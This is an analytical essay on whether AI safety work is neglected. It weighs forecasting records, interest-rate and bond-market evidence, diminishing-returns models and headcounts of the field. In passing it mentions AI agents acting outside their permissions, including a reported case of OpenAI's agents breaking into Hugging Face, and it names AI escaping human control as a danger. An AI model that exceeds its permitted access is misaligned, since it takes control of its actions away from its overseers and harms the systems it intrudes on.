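If most technical safety work does nothing to slow AI down, the simplest form of the corrective argument fails, because adding safety researchers won't counteract a bias towards speed. But society can also take too little care at any given pace. A company that protects its models better from thieves, without changing its release dates, has made the world safer. An altruist trying to prevent a catastrophe may care only about that gain in safety.

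Safety work can be worth doing even if it speeds AI up. Suppose a new technique lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent but brings powerful AI forward by a year. If losing that year of preparation adds 1 percentage point to the risk, the total is 8 percent and the technique is still worthwhile. If it adds 4 points, the total is 11 percent, and someone who cares only about the risk should reject the technique. Someone with an existing-people view might accept even the 11 percent risk in order to get powerful AI a year sooner.

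Altruists can also choose work that is harder to turn into speed. Stafford and colleagues suggest making the less powerful versions of a technology safer, so that competitors have a reason to use those instead. They also suggest sometimes holding back a small safety improvement until researchers can offer a large one. But if developers are already going as fast as they can, they would have used the small improvement to make AI safer, and holding it back delays that benefit.

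## Does society underrate AI?

The claim that society underrates AI could mean that people underrate how capable AI will become, how much good it could do, or how much harm it could do. The neglect argument depends on people underrating AI's capability and potential harm. If people underrate only the good, they may miss out on cures and cheaper products, but that wouldn't make them neglect the dangers.

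The dangers that the neglect argument calls grave, such as an AI that escapes human control, come mostly from AI far more capable than today's. Someone who expects AI to stay roughly as it is won't take them seriously. If people underrate only AI's capability, though, the surprise may be harmless, as it would be if chess programs improved much faster than anyone expected. People could also underrate only the harm that today's AI does, for instance to workers or elections.

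However, people can expect AI to become more capable without worrying about it. An executive might expect AI to outdo the best scientists within a few years and assume that it will be as easy to control as ordinary software. Evidence that people underrate AI's capability therefore supports only half of the neglect argument.

Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, so the public doesn't dismiss it. But a voter who expects fewer call-centre jobs may never have thought about whether AI could run a laboratory. Forecasters and investors provide more exact evidence, because forecasters give probabilities and dates, and investors lose money when they're wrong.

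### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts on global dangers and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world affairs. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), its follow-up report, compares their predictions with what happened. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts on each test.

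Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same advances in AI raise scores on all such tests. Still, some of the best forecasters available made these misses. The report supports the claim about capability much more than the claim about harm, since the participants who worried most about AI weren't noticeably better at short-run predictions.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have also revised their views upwards. Their estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose steeply in early 2022 and again after the release of ChatGPT, and was above 95 percent from autumn 2023. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, checked how this forecast moved close to each of thirty dates when leading companies released new models. It rose on ten of these occasions, fell on two and stayed flat on the rest. If forecasters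 are unbiased, upward and downward surprises should balance out over many questions. This is only one question, though, and a forecast this close to 100 percent has little room left to rise.

Metaculus users choose to spend their time on such questions, so they may expect more of AI than most people do. Economists have tended to expect less. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, although the answers depended on the wording. The disagreement doesn't show which group is wrong. AI researchers know more about the technology, but people who expect little of AI are less likely to become AI researchers.

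### Why extreme expectations should raise interest rates

Investors have more at stake than forecasters, since a wrong prediction can lose a pension fund billions but damages a forecaster's reputation only somewhat. Chow and colleagues therefore infer investors' expectations from long-term real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. They argue that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should push these rates up.

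Expected growth raises interest rates because people usually value an extra dollar less when they are richer. Under a common assumption, doubling someone's spending halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If everyone expects to spend 30 percent more next year, a lender who gives up a dollar today will want about $1.30 back, plus a little for having to wait. Few people want to save and many want to borrow against their future wealth, so the interest rate rises until saving matches borrowing.

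The reasoning about extinction is simpler. Lenders can't use the money they are repaid if they are dead, so if there is a 5 percent chance that nobody will be alive next year, a loan is worth about 5 percent less to them, and they will ask for about 5 percentage points more interest.

Economists summarise this reasoning in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *ρ* is how much people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't live to see it. *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If *σ* is 1 and both *ρ* and *g* are 1 percent, the interest rate is 2 percent. If *g* rises to 30 percent, the interest rate rises to 31 percent.

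Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates to what investors expect from AI. Rapid growth could raise companies' profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless. An investor who expected AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction might therefore pay an ordinary price for a share. But a high interest rate wouldn't show which of the two investors expected.

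Some evidence suggests that the rule works for ordinary growth. Chow and colleagues look at inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and find that growth tended to be faster after real rates had been high. They find a similar link in surveys of growth expectations covering 89 countries. But none of these countries has ever grown by 30 percent a year, so the rule is untested for growth that fast.

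### What low rates rule out

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was unlikely to arrive within that time, or markets were "radically underestimating" it. The second explanation is the neglect argument's claim about capability.

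Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought central banks' fight against inflation probably explained the rise since the pandemic, and he saw no sign that investors strongly expected anything like 30 percent growth soon.

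A rate of 2.75 percent can hide a good deal of uncertainty, however. Suppose that without transformative AI the 30-year rate would be 2 percent. A promise of $1 in thirty years would then cost about 55 cents. Now suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that by then they will be either dead or so rich that the dollar is worthless to them. They will pay 10 percent less for the promise, or about 50 cents, which works out as an interest rate of only 2.4 percent. Larger chances give these rates:

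| Chance that the dollar will be worthless to the lender | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

On these assumptions, a rate of 2.75 percent implies about a 20 percent chance of transformative AI. If the rate without transformative AI would have been 2.75 percent anyway, it implies no chance. Nobody knows what the rate would have been, so the market doesn't show whether investors ignore transformative AI or take it fairly seriously. Someone who thinks it is 90 percent likely within thirty years has to believe that investors are badly wrong, but someone can think it is 10 percent likely, which could be enough to justify safety work, without believing that.

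The rule also has exceptions. Chow and colleagues point out that new goods can keep money valuable however rich people become. If AI might invent a treatment that adds thirty years to your life, you have good reason to save for it. Money would also keep its value if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, because growth that lifted everyone equally wouldn't change who was richer than whom. And if AI makes people's future incomes much less certain, they may save more in case things go badly, which lowers interest rates.

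Low interest rates could be poor evidence that investors expect little of AI, and inequality may be the most important reason. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI can move wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who buy safe bonds may miss out on those gains or find that their work is worth less, so they expect to be poorer and save more.

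### How bond markets react to new models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, but a sudden change around an AI announcement is easier to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied the thirty release dates mentioned earlier, which cover releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. They tracked the yields on US government bonds (the interest rates investors earn by holding them) from thirty trading days before each release to thirty after.

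Long-term bond yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that they rise on news of faster growth. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, which is large for such bonds, and yields were still lower about six weeks after the release. The fall typically began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models.

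To see whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones. After they corrected for having tested many kinds of bond, the random dates produced changes as large as those within fifteen trading days of a release about 4 percent of the time. For the thirty-day window, the figure was 13 percent, and most researchers would consider that result too weak to rely on.

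Splitting the releases by how Metaculus users' forecasts changed made the pattern clearer. Yields fell clearly around the seventeen releases where the forecast date for general AI moved closer, and changed little around the other thirteen, where it moved further away. Leaving out any single release date made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

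The meaning of the fall is much less certain. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over all thirty releases. It would be strange if impressive new technology had made investors that much more pessimistic about growth. Alternatively, each release could have lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited wealth, by about 0.1 points. That is also hard to believe of the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner.

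Other explanations, such as Maresca's model, are consistent with investors being optimistic about AI. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save much of what they gain, often in safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors may not have been lowering their growth expectations. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, they propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. But insurance against an American default should then have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

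According to Andrews and Farboodi, a follow-up study by Daniel Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall around the release of models that companies keep to themselves but rise around the release of those that anyone can download. If that holds up, investors may care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it improves.

The bond evidence therefore counts against the idea that investors ignore AI, but it is weak evidence on whether they expect enough of it. If lower yields do mean good news about AI, the fact that yields fell on average would suggest that investors had been underrating AI before each release, because unbiased investors would be disappointed as often as they were impressed. But thirty releases in three years is a small sample.

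### Could share prices show the opposite mistake?

People who invest in AI companies seem to expect a great deal from AI. Halperin mentions Meta's bond of roughly $27 billion for data centres, and describes people in San Francisco staking tens of billions of dollars and their own careers on another industrial revolution. Andrews and Farboodi cite a study that tried to infer expectations from this spending and concluded that, combined with the industry's forecasts, it implies high expected growth for the whole economy, with a lot of uncertainty. So investors may be overrating AI while other people underrate it.

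Share prices also respond to stories. In February 2026 an essay by the research firm Citrini described a future in which AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. It went viral, and the stock market fell around the same time. Halperin saw this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But he also thought the essay's economics was flawed, because the money companies save on wages has to go to somebody. If the essay caused the fall, investors were reacting to a bad argument, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that share prices reflect good judgment.

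A bubble in AI shares wouldn't show that people overrate AI's effects. Suppose investors expect AI companies to make $200 billion a year in profit, but competition forces prices down and the companies make only $50 billion, even though AI is worth $2 trillion a year to its users. Their shares could lose three-quarters of their value despite AI having changed the economy. The internet likewise went on changing daily life after the dot-com crash of 2000. Halperin thinks AI could plausibly bring another boom like that of the late 1990s, with transformation arriving perhaps twenty years later, if at all.

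Share prices are an even weaker guide to harm, since a disaster would mostly hurt people other than the shareholders. High prices may mean that investors expect AI to be very capable and either don't expect it to do much harm or don't expect the companies to pay for any harm it does.

### The case that AI is overrated

The best-known argument that people expect too much of AI comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of putting those products to use. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. They expect hospitals and banks to be slow to trust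 AI with important decisions too, because mistakes there can do serious harm and both are closely regulated.

This view is consistent with AI's surprising results on mathematics and other tests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an AI can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. So the forecasters in the tournament may have underestimated AI's test scores without underestimating its effect on the world.

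The argument is better at showing that AI's benefits will arrive slowly than that its harms will. A hospital has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and win over its patients before AI improves its care, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without doing any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and they want governments to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. Building that resilience is safety work in the broad sense, so even their view doesn't imply that society already does enough.

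Many AI researchers also doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. But "unlikely" could easily mean a chance of 10 percent, and few people would ignore a 10 percent chance of something as serious as losing control of AI.

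In AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think general AI receives "outsized attention" while existing systems already need governing. They argue that people who treat general AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. They add that forecasts about it are personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and that putting them into a formula makes them look more certain than they are. In their view, the formula can then make any present harm seem trivial, because even a small chance of extinction outweighs it once you count all future generations.

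Loi and colleagues also suspect that the focus on extinction suits AI companies. If AI stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits won't matter, so a company loses little by worrying about extinction in public. Fear of discrimination or invasion of privacy threatens profits more, because it leads to rules that apply now.

The forecasters' record shows that personal judgements are weaker evidence than coin tosses, but the forecasters' errors were underestimates. And someone who refuses to put a probability on general AI still has to decide how much to prepare for it. The point about profits also applies less well to proposals that would cost companies money, such as a ban on training larger models.

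Loi and colleagues may be right that general AI gets too much attention in public debate even if society underprepares for it, because talking about a danger is much easier than reducing it. They also think society underrates the harms AI is already causing. They describe a path in which human rights violations weaken democracies, leaving countries unable to cooperate and the world unable to deal with its largest threats. If that path is as likely as they suggest, these may be the harms society underrates most, and many AI safety researchers may underrate them too.

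### What would tell these views apart?

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept another record score on a mathematics test, so it wouldn't settle much. They would find it harder to explain sustained growth in output per worker across many industries within a few years, or hospitals and courts leaving important decisions to AI without human checks. If AI passes every test people set it but growth stays at 2 or 3 percent for another decade, the people who expected 30 percent will have been wrong, at least about the timing. Halperin says that even 5 percent growth would be "astounding", so both camps could be wrong across a large range of outcomes in which AI still matters enormously.

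If long-term real interest rates rose by several percentage points in many countries, and neither inflation nor government debt explained the rise, that would suggest investors had changed their minds about AI. Rates that stay low are harder to interpret, because Maresca's model predicts low rates alongside a rise in the extra return on shares from 6 percent to over 20 percent. If rates stay low and shares earn ordinary returns, it becomes more likely that AI isn't transforming the economy.

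If AI shares crash but people keep using more AI, investors were probably wrong about profits. If users instead cancel their subscriptions because the products don't work, people had overrated what AI can do.

Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction after it came true, so evidence about harm has to come from smaller events. People who disagree about the danger could predict how much money criminals will steal with AI next year, or how often AI agents will act outside their permissions in independent tests. If the more worried forecasters are right more often, that would be a reason to take their larger fears more seriously. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would have been a good event to forecast, but it can only count for or against forecasters who gave a probability for something like it in advance.

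## When does neglect mean that extra effort does more good?

Even if society underrates AI, the neglect argument depends on diminishing returns. Extra effort often achieves more in a small field, since the first people to arrive take the easiest opportunities. But a field can also be small because there is little anyone can do in it.

### Three ratios that multiply

80,000 Hours wants to know how much good one more dollar, or one more person, would do if added to a problem. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three factors:

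| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Scale | Good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Solvability | Percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

When you multiply the three factors, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar.

For example, suppose a problem receives $500 million a year. An extra $1 million increases its resources by 0.2 percent. If each 1 percent increase solves 0.1 percent of the problem, the extra money solves 0.02 percent of it. If solving 1 percent is worth 1,000 units of good, the extra $1 million is worth 20 units.

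The formula is true by definition, and *Against neglectedness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes it as an elaborate way of writing "good done per extra person or dollar". It would still be true if you multiplied and divided by some unrelated number instead, but nobody could estimate the resulting terms. People can find out roughly what a field spends and guess what doubling that spending would achieve.

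The objection does show that the formula alone can't make a neglected problem the better choice. If doubling the money would solve a hundred times as much of a crowded problem as of a neglected one, the higher solvability could make up for the crowding. The usual rule that smaller fields are better depends on an assumption about how returns diminish.

### Why ten times the money means a tenth of the effect

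According to 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*, the most plausible assumption is that benefits grow with the logarithm of resources. If a field has resources *r*, its total benefit is then *k* ln(*r*), where *k* combines how important the problem is with how easy it is to solve. Doubling *r* always adds the same benefit, about 0.69*k*, whether the doubling costs a million dollars or a billion. The slope of this curve is *k*/*r*, so the next dollar does a tenth as much good in a field with the same *k* and ten times the resources.

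If two causes have the same *k*, but one receives $0.5 billion and the other $50 billion, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the less-funded cause. If the better-funded cause is instead 20 times as important, the next dollar does only 5 times as much good in the less-funded one.

The second comparison is less decisive than it sounds. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, so a lead of 100 to 1 is worth four points and a lead of 5 to 1 only about 1.4. It is reasonably confident in gaps of four points or more, and treats gaps of three or fewer as close calls. It also doesn't believe the largest gaps its scores produce, of around 10,000 to 1, because a score that high may contain a mistake.

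There is good evidence that returns diminish in some fields. 80,000 Hours reports that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost about $3,000 per life. Organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccines, have taken most of the $300 opportunities.

The evidence from research is harder to interpret. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* shows that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes far more researchers than it used to. But each doubling now adds vastly more transistors than one did in the 1970s, so returns have diminished in percentage terms but grown in the number of transistors added. With catastrophic risk, returns diminish faster if you count absolute amounts. If each doubling of effort halves a risk that starts at 10 percent, the first doubling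 removes 5 percentage points and the second only 2.5.

It also matters which resources we count. Malaria nets last about two years, so how much a new net helps depends on how many other nets people have received recently. A vaccine only has to be invented once, so 80,000 Hours counts everything ever spent on the research. If two research fields have each received $100 million a year, one for forty years and the other for five, the older field has had eight times the resources. AI safety includes both ongoing and one-time work. Monitoring a company's models has to continue for as long as the company runs them, but a method for detecting deception in AI could stay useful for years.

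### When other people already know what they are doing

If nobody funds a cause, others may have overlooked it, or they may have looked at it and found a problem that you haven't noticed. A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much it matters which explanation is true.

In the model, a cause that receives *r* dollars produces a benefit of (*P* + *u*) ln(*r*), so the next dollar does (*P* + *u*)/*r* of good. *P* is the part of the cause's importance and solvability that you can see, and *u* is the part you can't. *u* averages zero across causes, but other funders may know about it.

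If other funders choose causes at random, you can't learn anything about *u* from the size of a field. Your best estimate of what the next dollar does is then *P*/*r*, and the usual rule works perfectly.

If other funders know *u*, share your values and want to do as much good as possible, they will move money to wherever the next dollar does the most good, until it does equal good in every cause they fund. Suppose three causes have true values of 10, 5 and 1, and the funders have $160 million. They will give $100 million, $50 million and $10 million. The smallest cause gets a tenth of what the largest gets, but your dollar does equal good in all three. Some causes may get nothing because even the first dollar there would do less good than the next dollar elsewhere, which makes these causes the worst places to give. (The logarithm can't represent them, since it makes the first dollar infinitely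 valuable.)

Real funders are somewhere between fully informed and uninformed. If two causes look equally good to you, and one has $100 million and the other $10 million, the usual rule favours the smaller by 10 to 1. If there is an even chance that the difference in funding reflects knowledge you lack, and that the next dollar would do equal good in both, the smaller cause's expected lead falls to 5.5 to 1. So neglect still matters a good deal unless other funders are very well informed. It matters least when you are choosing between charities that careful donors with your values have already compared.

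80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when other people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Ageing, for instance, is behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think that would be extremely hard.

AI safety probably suffers from both kinds of neglect. Some of the neglect arises because companies wouldn't have to pay for most of the harm a disaster would do, and because future generations can't vote. Neither reason makes safety work less useful. But some capable researchers may have stayed away because they saw no way to make progress on controlling systems that nobody had built, and neglect of that kind is evidence that one more researcher would achieve less.

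*Neglectedness is not enough* points out that the reason for neglect also affects what kind of work is needed. If legislators ignore AI because they don't expect it to become very capable, a convincing demonstration might change their minds. If companies skip precautions because their rivals do, they may already know everything the demonstration would show, so a law would probably help more.

### Causes you value more than other people do

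In *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a set of research notes from 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano suggests starting from values instead of budgets. If you care about something *K* times as much as society does, you should expect spending on it to be *K* times as effective by your own values, other things being equal.

To see why, suppose $1 million can pay for either a playground or better lives for 10,000 hens. Society spends money on both until it is indifferent about which gets the next $1 million. You care about hens ten times as much as society does, so you value better lives for 1,000 hens as much as a playground. By your values, then, spending the next $1 million on hens does as much good as ten playgrounds.

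This argument doesn't depend on how fast returns diminish, because society already took that into account when deciding how much to spend. It also avoids much of the problem of hidden knowledge. If people spend little on hens because they don't care about them, their lack of interest isn't evidence that hens are hard to help.

For AI safety, the most obvious difference in values is over how much future generations matter. 80,000 Hours thinks society "dramatically" undervalues their interests. A longtermist who considers an AI catastrophe ten times as bad as society does should expect work that prevents one to be about ten times as effective as ordinary spending. This version of the neglect argument works even if nobody underrates AI. But it gives someone with an existing-people view no reason to act, since they may care about the catastrophe no more than society does.

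That person could still disagree with society about the facts. If society acts as though the chance of a catastrophe were 0.5 percent and you think it is 5 percent, preventing one again looks ten times as valuable to you as it does to society. But here society's opinion is evidence against yours. Giving the two estimates equal weight puts the chance at 2.75 percent, which cuts the lead from 10 to 1 to 5.5 to 1. How far you should move toward society's estimate depends on how good its judgement is, and the evidence from forecasting and markets is mixed. So someone whose case rests on society underrating AI should usually claim a smaller lead than the gap between the two estimates suggests.

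People can also spend too little by their own standards. Christiano suggests estimating how much society should care about a disaster from what it pays to prevent similar losses elsewhere. If a disaster would kill a thousand people and do $1 billion of damage, and society normally pays up to $10 million to save a life, then preventing the disaster is worth $11 billion, and removing a 1 percent chance of it is worth $110 million. If governments refuse to pay $20 million to remove that chance, they are neglecting the danger whether or not future generations count.

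Christiano's rule is limited because it depends on how much more you care than the *marginal* investor, the person who cares least about the cause among those who still fund it. Suppose society alone would give AI safety $100 million, and longtermists raise the total to $400 million. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does a quarter of the good it would have done without them, so a longtermist's advantage over ordinary spending falls from 10:1 to 2.5:1. An effective altruist therefore has to account for what other effective altruists have already given, as well as how their own values differ from the general public's.

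The rule also fails when people disagree about downsides as well as benefits. Suppose a regulation would delay AI by a month and slightly reduce the risk of disaster, and society considers it neither good nor bad on balance. A longtermist might think it excellent, and since society puts no effort into passing it, the return on a little effort could look infinite. But other people with similar values are probably already working to pass it, and people who want AI sooner may oppose it. Christiano thinks differences in values still strengthen the case for seeking such changes, but by an amount that is hard to calculate.

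The rule applies to projects that society is almost willing to fund. It does not justify supporting every unusual idea, because a project that nobody has seriously considered could be arbitrarily bad.

### What if half a solution is worth nothing?

Some problems do little good until somebody has solved them completely. *Against neglectedness* gives vaccines and cold fusion as examples, and adds that safe AI is another if any small mistake in its design could lead to disaster. If a solution takes exactly 10,000 years of work, all of it has to be done, hard parts and easy, so the hundredth year of work is worth no more than the nine-thousandth. If the field will complete only 5,000 years of work before it is too late, the problem won't be solved in time, so its neglect is a reason not to work on it.

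Nobody knows how much work AI safety needs, and this uncertainty can make the usual rule apply again. Suppose a solution might take anywhere from 100 to 1 million years of work, with a 25 percent chance for each tenfold range. Going from 1,000 years to 10,000 raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by another 25 points but takes ten times as much work. So an extra year does about a tenth as much in the second range as in the first, just as with logarithmic returns. The objection is much stronger if we know the problem is very large, because small amounts of work then have almost no chance of being enough.

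Much AI safety work isn't all-or-nothing. A test that catches one dangerous model, or better security at one company, is useful even if nobody ever finds a general way to make AI safe. The objection applies mostly to technical research that aims at a complete solution.

### Starting from nothing

The second person to join a field can achieve more than the first. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) describes looking into baitfish, fish stocking and the rodents people feed to pet snakes. At first he thought it was an advantage that nobody seemed to be working on them, but then he noticed how hard it is to start work in a new field. Newcomers have nobody to learn from, any organisation they start will consist of beginners, and they have to persuade donors to care about something the donors have never heard of. By contrast, someone who wants to fund a suicide hotline can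 give to one that already exists.

Šimčikas considers this only a minor argument against new causes, because trying one also shows whether it is promising. A commenter added that the size of the investment matters. If setting up a field costs $2 million and each further $1 million does 10 units of good, a donor with $1 million achieves nothing alone, while a donor with $10 million achieves 80 units. People should concentrate on a few causes when returns increase like this. If returns diminish instead, *Concave and convex altruism* recommends funding the best option until another becomes better, which usually means spreading money over several.

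Increasing returns can't last forever. There may be a few chances to save a life for $100, but there can't be trillions of dollars' worth of them, because that would save more people than exist, and nobody can push the risk of extinction below zero. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are most likely inside organisations, or when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. AI safety as a whole passed that size long ago, but some of its newer branches may not have. Work on the welfare of AI systems, which MacAskill wants effective altruists to take up, might still need someone to pay the set-up costs.

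The formula is also hard to apply to a problem that nobody is working on, because any increase from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that a problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search suggests otherwise, since even obscure problems usually have somebody working on them.

### How steeply do returns fall?

Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes three things people mean by "neglected". They may mean that extra resources would fund promising work, that they care about the cause more than society does, or that it receives little money. An altruist needs to know whether promising work is available. Budgets and differences in values are easier to measure, but Oesterheld argues that they are useful only as evidence about whether such work is available. He adds that they are hard to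 interpret because the curve of diminishing returns can have different scales and shapes.

A larger problem can have more easy opportunities, so its returns diminish more slowly as spending grows. Suppose the benefit is *k* ln(1 + *r*/*s*), where *s* is roughly the amount of money at which the easy opportunities begin to run out. The next dollar then adds *k*/(*s* + *r*) of benefit. If *s* is $10 billion for both causes in the earlier example, the next dollar does about 6 times as much good in the $0.5 billion cause as in the $50 billion one, instead of 100 times as much. A commenter on *Everything is neglected* makes this point about climate change, which has had far more input than AI safety but may not have had a larger share of what it needs.

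The steepness of the curve matters just as much. Economists often assume that the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*r*^*η*, where *η* (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic returns are the case where *η* is 1. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the large funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but used an *η* of 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health. Here is what different values would mean for the $0.5 billion and $50 billion causes:

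| *η* | If the causes are equally important | If the larger is 20 times as important |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (returns don't diminish) | Equal | Larger wins by 20 to 1 |
| 0.375 | Smaller wins by 5.6 to 1 | Larger wins by 3.6 to 1 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | Smaller wins by 100 to 1 | Smaller wins by 5 to 1 |
| 1.5 | Smaller wins by 1,000 to 1 | Smaller wins by 50 to 1 |

When the larger cause is 20 times as important, extra effort does more good in the smaller one only if *η* is above about 0.65. Nobody has measured *η* for AI safety, and a figure for malaria charities may be a poor guide to it. The same funder has used values both above and below 0.65, so the comparison is too sensitive to *η* to settle a career choice.

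A person's abilities can also outweigh how neglected a field is. 80,000 Hours notes that in many fields the top performers often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person. Someone who could be an outstanding climate scientist but only a mediocre AI researcher may do more good in climate science, even though it is more crowded.

### Who is working on the problem?

How neglected a field looks depends on how broadly it is defined. Malaria looks more neglected than global health as a whole, and almost any crowded field includes a topic that few people have studied. Linda Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, therefore proposes counting the resources that go to a particular solution. By that measure, a method for checking whether a country is secretly training a powerful AI might be neglected even if AI policy is crowded, and another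 paper on a popular safety test might add little even if AI safety as a whole is small.

Some people work on a problem without meaning to. Biomedical researchers have probably done more to slow ageing than the few people who study it directly, and AI companies that make their products more reliable for customers may also make them safer. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort and lowers its estimate of solvability to allow for accidental effort. Including accidental effort in the count and also lowering solvability because of it would count it twice.

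Other people's future effort matters too. If governments are about to put ten times as much money into AI safety, a researcher whose results are needed in ten years is in effect joining a much larger field than today's. But someone who starts now can help decide how the later money is spent and train the people who will spend it.

The resources devoted to a problem are hardest to count when people work against each other. For example, some climate campaigners promote nuclear power and others try to stop it. *Against neglectedness* points out that even if the two campaigns cancelled out perfectly, a count of resources would include both and make climate change look less neglected. Subtracting one side's spending from the other's isn't right either, because an extra dollar may achieve less when both sides are already spending heavily.

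A simple model of contests shows this. Suppose a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent on it. If both sides spend $10 million, the chance is 50 percent. The table gives the effect of adding $1 million in support:

| Already spent for the bill | Already spent against it | Chance of passing | Chance after another $1 million in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% | 67% |
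| $10 million | $10 million | 50% | 52% |
| $1 million | $19 million | 5% | 10% |
| $19 million | $1 million | 95% | 95% |

The last three contests are equally crowded by total spending, at $20 million each, but the extra $1 million adds about 4.5 percentage points when supporters are heavily outspent and only about 0.2 when they are far ahead. The first two contests both have net spending of zero, but the extra $1 million has seven times the effect in the one with less total spending. A donor therefore needs to know how much each side spends, not just the total or the difference.

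This affects AI policy because companies may lobby against the safety bills that advocates support. If both sides have large budgets, the issue could look crowded even when the advocates are badly outspent. It is less clear whether the money companies spend on building AI should count as opposition. They aren't trying to make AI dangerous, and some of that money pays for work that makes it safer. If all of it counted as opposition, almost any amount of safety work would look neglected. But leaving it all out would ignore the spending that makes new safety work necessary.

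## How much effort goes into AI safety?

The neglect argument depends on AI safety being a small field. How small it looks depends on whether you count people or money, and on which work you count as safety.

### Eleven hundred people, or several thousand

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public count of people working on AI safety. He searched for organisations in the field, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on safety. His estimate was about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

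On his figures, about 135 of these 1,100 people work for three government bodies: Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. About 110 work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta. Most of the rest are at charities, universities and small companies.

The number for the big companies is probably far too low. McAleese counts 40 people at Anthropic, but *Have we already lost?* estimated that Anthropic employs more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Both can be right only if each of those 40 is worth about 27 people elsewhere.

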